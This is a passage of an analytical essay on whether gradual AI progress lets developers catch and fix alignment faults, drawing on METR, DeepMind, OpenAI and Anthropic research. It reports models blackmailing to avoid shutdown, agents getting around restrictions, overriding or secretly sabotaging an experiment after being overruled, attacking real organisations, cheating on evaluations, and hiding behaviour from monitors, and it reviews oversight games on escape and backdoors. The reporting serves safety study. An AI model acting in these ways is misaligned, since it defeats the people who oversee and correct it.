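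How smooth progress looks depends considerably on whether unreleased models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single step at Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. The newer internal models continue the climb, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. So it was reasonable in the spring to read Mythos Preview as a one-off, and by the autumn only people with access to Anthropic's unreleased models could have known that this reading was failing.

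METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but it thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. This is compatible with Anthropic's claim that humans were behind the advances in Mythos Preview. METR also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

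Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. It also cancelled a planned check on how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR had no unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. The published evidence for an acceleration is therefore mostly the AECI, and attributing that acceleration to AI depends largely on METR's judgment.

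In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) considers the assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She works at METR but took no part in the project and has not seen the redacted evidence. She argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Capability grows through both more computation and better software. If each had supplied half of the earlier growth and computation kept growing at its old pace, software would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

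Researchers also need computers to test their ideas, so software progress depends on computing power as well as labour. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, in which case tripling the rate of software progress takes nine times the labour, and her range becomes four to nine. As the easy improvements run out, keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. She settles on about ten, though she is very uncertain, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve.

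This arithmetic depends heavily on how far labour can make up for scarce computation, and in April Anthropic was much less optimistic about that. Its staff reported roughly a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain about ten times as large, or around fortyfold. If that estimate still holds and progress rises with a fixed power of labour, a twelvefold gain would make progress only about 1.6 times as fast. Either AI's help speeds up progress more than Anthropic thought in April, or something else accounts for part of the doubling.

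Cotra's larger worry is that the acceleration could compound. She says a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That result depends on the acceleration being real, coming mostly from AI and continuing to compound. The published evidence is weaker for the second condition than for the first, and weakest for the third.

She also thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. METR's central estimate is close to that threshold, but its interval extends well below it. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR calls it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, while agreeing that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

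The speed-up surprised people who follow the subject closely, though a trend can go faster than experts predicted and still be smooth in retrospect. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who studies this question, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### The record and approximate continuity

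DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity allows surprises as long as they are not too large, too frequent or too general. The record mostly supports the assumption about size. The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out a long attack from start to finish on a simulated network called Cooling Tower. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. That is a real jump, but Mythos Preview still usually failed. Progress on exploits that let an attacker run any code they like fits the assumption less well, since earlier models rarely produced them and Mythos Preview often did.

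Frequency is harder to judge because DeepMind sets no number. On broad measures, two advances stand out between 2024 and the spring of 2026: the first reasoning models and Mythos Preview. Fable 5.2 may be a third. Anthropic treated Mythos Preview as an emergency, restricting access and paying for a large effort to repair software before others could attack it. A company can probably do that once a year, but doubling the pace of progress brings the releases that need such a response closer together.

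The evidence on generality is the most encouraging, and it counts somewhat against a core of general intelligence, at least in the models built so far. The acceleration since 2024 is strongest in mathematics and programming, and it did not show up on the WeirdML benchmark. Mythos Preview was far ahead of trend at exploiting software, but Anthropic found that it did not seem close to replacing the company's senior researchers. Anthropic describes a case in which a user asked the model to make a program run faster, and it ended up running about 160 more experiments, most of them with identical code, to get a faster time by chance. A model with gaps like that would probably struggle to carry out a long, careful plan.

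Almost all of these measurements plot progress against dates, whereas DeepMind's assumption concerns progress relative to inputs such as research effort and computation. If METR is right that AI labour caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, research effort rose along with capability, and a doubled pace is compatible with approximate continuity. Checking this would require figures on research effort and computation that the companies mostly don't publish. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's latest survey of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Once a model has passed nearly every available test, a modest improvement and a very large one can produce almost the same score.

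## How gradual progress lets developers correct mistakes

The main argument that gradual progress supports confidence in prosaic alignment is that developers can correct their mistakes while the mistakes still do little harm. Suppose a company trains a model to write software and notices that it sometimes cheats by editing the tests that check its code. The model can't do much harm, and a few engineers can deal with the cheating in an afternoon. They work out that training rewarded the model for passing the tests by any means. They change the reward, check that the cheating has stopped, and train the next model the same way. That model is only slightly more capable, so the change works on it too. It will probably have some new fault, which the company handles in the same way, and this process continues up to very capable systems.

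Every step in this story depends on an assumption. The cheating has to appear while the model is still weak, and in a form that somebody notices. The engineers have to look for the cause instead of just blocking that one trick, and they have to be able to find it. Their test has to detect cheating in general, or a model that has learned to cheat more discreetly will pass it. The next model has to resemble the current one closely enough for the same training to have the same effect. And the engineers have to finish all this before the next model is in use.

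When each model is only slightly more capable than the last, developers are more likely to notice a fault early, and a fix is more likely to work on the next model. Finding the cause and testing the fix mostly take calendar time, so progress that is smooth but very fast doesn't help with those steps.

Gradual progress also gives developers more than one try at fixing a fault. If finding a fault, diagnosing it, testing a fix and carrying the fix over to the next model each succeed 90% of the time, a developer will fix a given fault on the first try only about 66% of the time. If the fault survives into a model that is still too weak to do serious damage, the developer can try again, and the chance of success within three tries is about 96%. With a single jump from weak models to dangerous ones, it would stay at 66%. But the 96% figure assumes that the tries fail independently, which is doubtful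 because a fault that escaped one set of tests may escape the next for the same reason.

### The optimists of 2019

In 2019, AI Impacts interviewed five researchers who were relatively optimistic about AI safety: Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave, Robin Hanson and Ernest Davis. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) reports that all five seemed to expect progress without a discontinuity. They were often optimistic because they believed that AI would develop gradually and that people would fix problems as they found them.

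Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and is the first author of its paper on approximate continuity, was a doctoral student in 2019. That year he gave a very rough 90% chance that AI would not wipe out humanity by working against it, even without extra effort from longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future. His main reason was that he expected a gradual takeoff. He thought AI systems would fail in smaller ways before they could cause extinction, and that people would learn from those failures. He stressed that gradual progress need not be slow. He imagined AI going from twice human ability to three times and then four times, and said he would be pretty worried if it went suddenly from twice to 10,000 times.

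When Shah assumed a discontinuous takeoff instead of a gradual one and changed nothing else, his estimate of the chance of doom rose from about 10% to about 70%, though he had much less confidence in the higher number than in his others. Most of his other reasons for optimism also depended on gradual progress. For example, he expected AI somewhat smarter than people to think in concepts that people could still recognise, which would make it easier to supervise, but he considered this argument quite weak if AI jumped far past human level.

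He thought a likely crux of the disagreement was whether machine-learning researchers would actually solve the problems they found. He expected them to, whereas pessimists expected "a bandaid fix that doesn't scale". He didn't know why their intuitions differed. As he described MIRI's view, alignment is so hard that trial and error would produce only solutions that appear to work. He said historical studies of how people dealt with other new technologies could change his mind.

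Gleave was less sure about the researchers. He expected many more people to work on safety as powerful AI came closer, but he thought the field was almost obsessed with flashy results and would not focus on reliability without strong outside or commercial pressure. Bergal noticed that many of the optimists' reasons were not technical, and thought economists or sociologists might be better placed to judge some of them. Predicting whether companies will fix causes or patch symptoms requires knowing how companies behave, and in 2019 there was very little evidence about AI companies.

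In an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025 and published in 2026, Shah said that prosaic methods would probably prevent catastrophic misalignment. He has seen no compelling argument that such misalignment is the likely outcome, and he still thinks developers will see many of the problems in advance and make progress on them. But he added that the methods must keep working when AI becomes strong enough to take over, and that an AI that knew where this point was could behave well until it got there.

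He also doesn't regard the good behaviour of current models as much evidence about the harder problem, because he originally worried about systems whose arguments people could not follow, and current models are not like that. His optimism depends more on researchers being able to start work on that problem early, for example by developing better ways to supervise models and understand their internal workings.

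### What DeepMind and OpenAI conclude

Shah and colleagues draw two practical conclusions from the approximate continuity of AI progress. DeepMind can test its safety methods on real models as it goes, and discover mistaken assumptions that show up only as capabilities improve. It can also limit its planning to capabilities that might plausibly arrive over the next several increases in scale, and leave more powerful systems for later. They concede that if AI went in one step from today's chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

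Shah says his team usually looks between three months and five years ahead. If the team were unprepared for what was coming, the company might slow down, pause development or talk to governments, according to a passage quoted in *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*. The short planning horizon makes the work manageable because nobody has to solve the alignment of superintelligence first, but the plan would help very little if progress jumped suddenly.

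DeepMind treats a model's abilities and its inclinations differently. Shah told 80,000 Hours that a company can often rely on tests of an earlier model's dangerous abilities, provided it leaves a safety margin, because abilities grow fairly smoothly. He does not think the same is true of a model's tendency to misbehave, because small changes in its later training can have a large effect. He therefore wants developers to test for bad tendencies before each release whenever their case for safety depends on the model behaving well. Approximate continuity is an assumption about capability only, so a model could be slightly more capable than its predecessor and still behave much worse.

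OpenAI at first held back GPT-2 because it thought AGI would arrive in a jump. On that view, developers learn about safety by treating current systems with far more caution than their power seems to warrant. OpenAI now thinks progress is continuous, which favours releasing each system and learning from it. That conclusion is convenient for a company that sells access to its models, though it may still be right. OpenAI also says it is cautious about assuming "alignment by default", and that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones.

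DeepMind and OpenAI both value real use because it reveals things laboratory tests miss. DeepMind's researchers point out that a large number of users will probably discover an ability the developer overlooked. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI looks for unknown faults by having reasoning models study how users respond. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error more generally. AEI's *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment* applies his work on risk to AI, and argues that people who stop because the next step might be dangerous give up the knowledge they would need to manage the danger.

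### A fault that earlier tests had missed

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI reported finding and correcting faults in a model built to work alone for very long periods. When OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access, the model sometimes took unwanted actions that existing tests had not revealed. Earlier models had generally stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

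OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training the model to remember them kept it well behaved for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can interrupt it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI then restored limited access, and it had seen no further serious attempts to get around the safeguards when it published its account several weeks later.

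This is good evidence that gradual progress lets developers correct mistakes. The faults appeared while access was limited, OpenAI found at least part of the cause, and better results on the new tests coincided with safer behaviour in real use. It is also some evidence against the fear that companies only treat symptoms, since OpenAI retrained the model as well as adding a monitor.

However, earlier models had shown no clear sign of the problem. OpenAI found it in the new model itself, so avoiding serious damage depended on that model being too weak, and its access too limited, to cause it. The problem was also easier to understand because the model had openly described what it was doing in at least one case. Part of the remedy is a monitor outside the model, which can stop a bad action but does not remove the tendency behind it. A few weeks is also a short time to look for rare failures.

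### Whether fixes have carried over

The best-documented fix concerns blackmail. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Anthropic says it did not know at first what caused such failures in its Claude 4 models, or which remedies would work outside the scenarios it had caught. It then made fairly simple changes to its safety training, adding examples of good behaviour, some extra training tasks and synthetic data for the model that scores behaviour during training. In January 2026, Anthropic's Jan Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that this kind of misbehaviour had fallen to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

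Leike also reports a broader improvement on Anthropic's main measure of alignment, an automated audit in which one AI tries to draw another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the Claude 4 models released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time. This was a reversal, since several heavily trained models from early 2025 had cheated or deceived so often that Leike wrote an internal memo about his worries.

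Some of the improvement could have come from models recognising the audit as a test. Anthropic tried to estimate how much by examining the models' internal workings, and Leike concludes that the effect was minor compared with the real progress. For Opus 4.5, the company found and removed a set of training data that had made the model more aware of tests, and the final model was less aware of them and better behaved. Leike can't say whether the same is true of other companies' models.

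Outside measurements partly support the view that developers correct mistakes over time. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models would continue misbehaviour they had apparently already begun. Claude 3 Haiku avoided continuing about 58% of the time, while the much newer Claude Haiku 4.5 did so about 92% of the time and GPT-5.2 94%. Release date predicted the result better than size did, as one would expect if developers were accumulating fixes. Haiku 4.5 did better than the larger but slightly older Sonnet 4.5, probably because its safety training was more recent. But most models openly acknowledged the earlier misbehaviour less than 10% of the time, and even the best, Opus 4.5, did so only about 48% of the time.

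*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) compared older and newer models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI on undesirable traits. The newer model scored lower in 26 of 30 comparisons. Chance would very rarely produce this result if the comparisons were independent, but they come from only four pairs of models.

Newer models can be worse than older ones on some measures. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) measured how often hostile prompts drew harmful answers from two generations of four model families. From the older generation to the newer, the rate fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen but rose by 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude, although Claude's answers remained the least harmful overall. For GPT, text-only attacks became slightly less successful, while attacks with images became 18% more successful. Safety training for one kind of input had evidently not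 carried over fully to another.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the blackmail research, acknowledges the progress on the original scenarios but describes failures in new ones. In one, a model works as a research agent on a fictional project at an AI company, and the project's leader overrules its objections to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of those. Claude models never hid what they did in this scenario, but Opus 4.5 interfered without permission in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. GPT-5.4 interfered without permission in 5 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7.

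These numbers do not fall steadily with each generation. But 20 runs are too few to rank models, and the researchers had searched for scenarios that made particular models fail, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. They do show that fixing one known fault can leave related faults in place. Leike reports almost no blackmail-type misbehaviour in the line of models that includes Opus 4.5, yet Opus 4.5 still overrode its managers in 40% of these runs.

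The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* describes a more serious failure, which took place outside a simulation. During a routine cybersecurity test in July 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters. In October, it published an investigation of why one of the agents, Claude Mythos 5, had attempted an attack on the software supply chain. So although audit results had improved since 2025, models could still misbehave seriously, at least when some safety filters were switched off.

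In August 2026, Anthropic tested more directly whether a fix carries over. Its researchers had AI agents look for training methods that reduce common faults such as deception and flattery. The best method remained effective on a model 4.5 times larger and held up in audits that ran over many turns of conversation. This comes close to what the correction argument requires, though a successor can differ in ways other than size.

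The evidence suggests that developers can fix the faults they know about, and that these fixes often carry over to later models. It gives much less support to the idea that the total number of serious faults is shrinking. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but thinks they have not improved enough to match the higher stakes.

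### Where the process can break down

A fault in a stronger model may not exist in weaker ones. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that enough reinforcement learning on long-term tasks that involve influencing the world will select for misaligned agents. Such tasks reward a model for acquiring resources and power, because these are useful for almost any long-term goal. Developers would not find this fault in models trained only on short tasks, however carefully they looked.

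Shah answers part of this. He expects companies to train models on tasks lasting at most a week or a month, which he thinks would naturally produce a model that grabs short-term rewards, not one that wants to take over the world. But he grants that habits learned on short tasks could carry over to long ones. OpenAI's experience in 2026 also shows that longer tasks can bring out faults that shorter ones do not, though those faults were far less serious than the ones Hubinger fears.

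A commenter in *Rohin Shah on AGI safety* suggests that if AI has to change fundamentally before it becomes dangerous, the important faults may appear only after that change, and work on current models may be largely irrelevant to them. The guest in an interview introduced by Reed similarly expects a "phase shift" as models pass human intelligence. Leike thinks researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models produce. Once they can't, which could happen even if capability grows smoothly, improving a model will be more like raising its score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust.

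The process can also fail when a fix hides a fault. Shah and colleagues warn that a developer who uses a monitor to train a model may teach it to hide its bad behaviour from the monitor. Something similar can happen without deliberate training against the monitor, because a company that keeps adjusting its models until they pass its tests will eventually get models that pass, whether or not it has removed the underlying fault. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) notes that a model can correctly answer that lying is wrong and still lie when telling the truth has a downside, and that benchmark scores do not reliably predict how models behave in use.

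*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, by a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, describes a persistent fault of this kind. The researcher thinks current models pursue something like apparent success at a task, mainly because of poor reinforcement learning. He doesn't think they are deliberately plotting anything, but he expects the fault to be catastrophic eventually if nobody solves it. It is especially troublesome for the argument that gradual progress lets developers correct mistakes, because developers judge whether a fix has worked partly by how successful the model looks.

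Lastly, the process can fail if the next model arrives too soon. Anthropic had about four months between the Claude 4 models and Sonnet 4.5, but only eight weeks between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. If METR is right that the company's progress has roughly doubled in pace, each month now also brings a larger change in capability. Leike himself warns that faster AI research might leave little time to work out how to align superintelligence. Shah is less worried because he expects a full intelligence explosion to come years after the first automated AI research, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him.

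Suppose a fix takes four months to develop after a fault is discovered. If a company releases a model every six months, the fix is ready for the next one. If it releases a model every three months, the fix misses the next model and has to work on the one after that, which is two steps more capable than the model its designers studied. Faster progress can therefore increase the difference in capability between the model a fix was designed for and the model it is first used in, even if each model is only a small improvement on the last.

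Safety fixes can also be slow for ordinary engineering reasons. Shah told 80,000 Hours that a model like Google's Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from speed to the number of languages it supports, and that a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly affect the others. A company can therefore make only a few safety changes to a model at a time. It can update filters outside the model much more quickly, but filters don't solve every problem, and they leave the fault in the model, where it can carry over to the next model.

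## Using one generation of AI to align the next

Each new model creates more alignment work for its developer, but existing models can do some of it. An existing model can supervise a stronger successor by scoring the successor's answers during training and watching for bad behaviour after deployment. It can also do alignment research, inventing and testing safety methods much faster than people could. Both uses tend to work better when the next model is only a little stronger than the last.

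### The oversight gap

Today's safety training depends on someone who can tell good behaviour from bad. People can usually do this for a short answer to an everyday question. But *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, where nobody could reliably tell whether the code was safe to run. The oversight gap is the difference in capability between a supervisor and the model it supervises. If the gap is too wide, the supervisor rewards work that only looks good, and training teaches the model to produce more of it.

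Researchers have long hoped to align advanced AI by bootstrapping, in which people align a model slightly more capable than themselves, that model helps them align a slightly more capable one, and so on. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an outside reconstruction of OpenAI's strategy, gives the example of using GPT-5 to align GPT-6. The essay argues that continuity is worth having even if takeoff is fairly fast, because continuity makes bootstrapping more likely to work.

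A sudden jump in capability removes the intermediate models that would have supervised their successors. If capability jumps from 100 to 180 on some scale, the model at 100 has to supervise the one at 180, because no model at 140 exists. *takes on takeoff* lists this among its reasons to care about discontinuities, but gives more weight to the simpler worry that safety techniques may stop working after a jump.

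The gap in capability between a new model and whatever supervises it depends on the size of each step between generations, not how long the step takes. A smooth trend does not guarantee small steps. If a company goes straight from a modest training run to an enormous one, the new model may be exactly as capable as the trend predicted and still be far more capable than anything available to supervise it.

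### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns and his colleagues at OpenAI wanted to study the oversight gap before superhuman models existed, so they used small models to supervise large ones. They first trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained a large model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, which showed the best it could do. Their measure was the "performance gap recovered":

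PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the best possible score is 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its teacher would have a PGR of 0.

The students nearly always outperformed their teachers. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when supervised by a GPT-2-level model. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model has already learned the task in earlier training, so the labels only have to indicate what its trainers want. But students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, a task central to training AI assistants.

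The researchers also tested bootstrapping, by putting two models of intermediate size between the teacher and the final student. The smaller steps helped considerably on chess puzzles, where students had done badly with much weaker teachers, but only slightly on language tasks and not at all on predicting preferences. This makes sense, because students had recovered little of the preference gap even when their teachers were nearly as strong as they were. A better training method sometimes mattered more than smaller steps. When the researchers rewarded students for being confident in their own predictions, even when these contradicted the teacher's labels, recovery on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between teacher and student.

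These results are from 2023 and concern student models that had no incentive to mislead their teachers. The students were also trained on a great deal of human writing, which already included examples of the level of performance the researchers were trying to elicit. A superhuman model's training data may contain no examples of superhuman work.

### Supervising an adversary

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens when the stronger model is trying to win. They set up four games between a supervisor, the "Guard", and a model trying to defeat it, the "Houdini". Every model played both roles against the others and received a separate Elo rating for each. The ratings predict how often the Guard wins:

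p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

G is the Guard's rating and H is the Houdini's. A Guard has an even chance of winning when the ratings are equal, and wins about one game in eleven when it is 400 points behind. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general Elo rating, which came from a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They used the fitted trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the target's general rating were 400 points above the first supervisor's.

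| Game | The supervisor's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing two opposing debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

These estimates already assume the best number of intermediate supervisors. The result for Debate should be compared with a baseline of 50%, since a judge who guesses is right half the time.

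Supervisors gained more from general capability than their adversaries did in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, while adversaries gained more in Backdoor Code. In Debate and Wargames, stronger adversaries did hardly any better than weaker ones, so the low figure for Wargames probably has more to do with the game favouring escape than with the capability gap. In Backdoor Code, stronger models were better only at writing backdoors that worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

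A 400-point gap is much larger than the usual difference between one release and the next, and the researchers had told the models to play the villain in fairly simple games. The percentages are therefore a poor forecast of whether oversight will fail in practice. The analysis of intermediate steps is more useful. If a supervisor beats an equally capable adversary 97% of the time, each extra point of general rating adds one point in the game, and the target is 800 points stronger than the supervisor, then Engels and colleagues' formula gives a single step about a 24% chance of success. If the gap is split into four steps, with each newly vetted model supervising the next, all four succeed about 68% of the time. But if equally capable supervisors and adversaries are evenly matched, one step succeeds only 1% of the time, and splitting it in two lowers this to 0.8%. Small steps help when the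 method of supervision already works well across small gaps, as the chess and preference experiments also suggest.

### How small the steps should be

Even with a good method, each extra round of training and testing is another chance for something to go wrong. A model with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off between taking more steps and taking larger ones. Developers have to cross a gap of 800 points in n equal steps of size g, and each step fails with probability 0.01 + g²/1,000,000. The first term is a fixed risk, such as a mistake in a safety test, and the second grows with the square of the oversight gap.

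| Number of steps | Size of each step | Risk per step | Overall risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 65% | 65% |
| 4 | 200 | 5% | 18.5% |
| 8 | 100 | 2% | 14.9% |
| 16 | 50 | 1.25% | 18.2% |
| 32 | 25 | 1.06% | 29% |

Smaller steps help until the fixed risks of each step add up. The best step size is about 100 points, where the fixed risk of a step equals the risk from the gap. If better testing cut the fixed risk to 0.1% per step, the best plan would have about 25 steps and an overall risk of about 5%. Careful testing therefore makes gradual progress more valuable.

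In the model, a single large jump in otherwise gradual progress raises the overall risk. If seven of eight steps are 50 points and the other is 450, the overall risk is about 28%, most of it from the jump, compared with 14.9% for eight equal steps.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but a supervisor that fails to detect a certain kind of deception may train a successor that also fails to detect it. Successive models may be especially likely to miss the same problems if they are very similar, so the similarity that makes supervision easier could also make the supervisor's errors harder to notice.

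The risk also accumulates over time if developers keep producing new models. Engels and colleagues define a "control half-life", the time until the chance of still being in control falls to 50%. If each round carries a 2% risk of permanent failure, the half-life is about 34 rounds, which is more than eight years at one round every three months but less than three years at one round a month.

### A test on a commercial model

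The experiment closest to real bootstrapping so far comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the Anthropic paper whose fixes carried over to larger models. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its safety training. Sonnet 5 had to design training data to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in that model, including deception and power seeking. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit. The version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released, after full safety training, scored 72%.

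Sonnet 5's solution used only about 2,400 training examples. However, the comparison makes it look better than it is, because Sonnet 5 repeatedly tuned its data to improve its score on this kind of audit. The audit also covered only the ten chosen faults, and the early version of Opus 4.8 had already received some safety-related training.

The gap was also tiny, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 on the ECI and Opus 4.8 scoring 158. Two points is five to seven weeks of progress at the recent pace, and a single release can bring a larger gain. So the experiment supports using one model to train a slightly stronger one, but it doesn't show how quickly the method gets worse as the gap widens.

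Supervisors can oversee models further beyond their own abilities if they can read the models' reasoning, since following an argument is often easier than producing it. OpenAI has relied heavily on this method, but its chief scientist, Pachocki, reports in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that it is becoming less dependable, partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down.

### Whether help arrives before danger

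Using AI to help solve alignment depends on AI becoming able to do the needed research before it becomes able to escape human control and cause a catastrophe. In that case, developers can use it for this research while it is still fairly safe. If AI gains both abilities at once, the help comes too late, because developers would already need to have solved alignment to use the AI safely.

Suppose AI becomes helpful at 100 on some scale and dangerous at 120. If each model is five points better than the last, about four models will be helpful without being dangerous. If each model is 50 points better, there is only a 40% chance of getting even one such model, assuming the steps are equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale.

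A jump therefore makes the ordering problem more likely, but not certain. If AI jumps from 105 to 155, developers still have a helpful model at 105 that they could use before the jump. Smooth growth does not guarantee help either. If AI becomes dangerous at 100 and helpful only at 120, small steps only let developers see the danger approaching in more detail.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote two essays in 2025 in favour of relying on AI's help. *AI for AI safety* describes a race between two feedback loops. AI speeds up the development of more capable AI in the first, and work on keeping AI safe in the second. If only the first loop gets large amounts of AI labour, Carlsmith thinks human safety researchers will probably be too slow to keep up. "Sweet spot" is his term for the period when AI can greatly help but cannot yet disempower humanity. He thinks it is unclear whether we will get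 one, and he particularly doubts that it would last long.

The point at which AI becomes dangerous also depends on how well people defend themselves. Better computer security and monitoring could raise the level of capability a model needs to take over, which would widen the sweet spot. AI can help build those defences, possibly before it can do good alignment research.

Carlsmith's other essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that somebody would probably have an AI capable of the necessary alignment research for at least some period before losing control. He thinks an AI able to take control from people could also do alignment research as well as top human experts, partly because a rogue AI would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself.

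This is plausible, but it gives no estimate of how long the period would be. As a MIRI researcher pointed out in a reply to OpenAI, nobody knows how far apart the two thresholds are, or whether they are meaningfully different. Even if an AI has the ability, developers may not be able to use it, because an AI with its own aims could hold back its best work or sabotage the research.

How long the sweet spot lasts also depends on how fast AI improves. A sweet spot 20 points wide lasts a year if AI gains 20 points a year, and six months if it gains 40. Faster AI researchers would probably make up for only part of the lost time.

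Carlsmith's main answer to pessimists is that developers could first aim for an AI that safely does alignment research at the level of top human experts, instead of trying to align superintelligence in one go. This can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and developers who succeeded would then have far more help with alignment. He contrasts this with a view he attributes to MIRI's leadership, that AI labour will remain unhelpful or unsafe until people make radical progress on alignment by themselves.

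OpenAI has adopted a plan of this kind. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that can choose its own questions and run experiments with less human supervision. Pachocki wants OpenAI to work through the alignment problem with such a system. He doubts researchers will soon have a satisfactory theory of how models generalize from their training to new situations, at least without help from more powerful AI.

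The same system would also speed up work on capabilities, and Pachocki acknowledges that progress on alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in intelligence. He expects "capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" over the next few years. He seems to mean the total gain over that period, which could still follow existing trends. But if that gain came in only a few releases, each generation would have much more trouble supervising the next, and OpenAI would have fewer chances to use a helpful model before a dangerous one arrived.

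### What automated researchers have done

AI is already useful for some alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe nine AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, that worked on the teacher-and-student problem from 2023. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a set of chat preferences, the kind of task on which OpenAI's students had done worst. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

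The agents' best idea also worked on mathematics and programming problems, though another promising idea failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they had not drawn out the model's knowledge properly, but note that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular data and models used to develop them.

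The agents found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. Some changed their answer to a single test question and watched whether their score rose, to find the right answer. Others ran programs that the student was supposed to judge without running them. Wen and colleagues conclude that designing measures on which agents can improve without cheating is becoming the main difficulty, in place of coming up with ideas and testing them.

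Chen and colleagues tested a wider range of alignment work. Besides the experiment with Sonnet 5, they had agents based on Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten faults in smaller models. They also collected ideas from 28 human safety researchers for reducing seven of those faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

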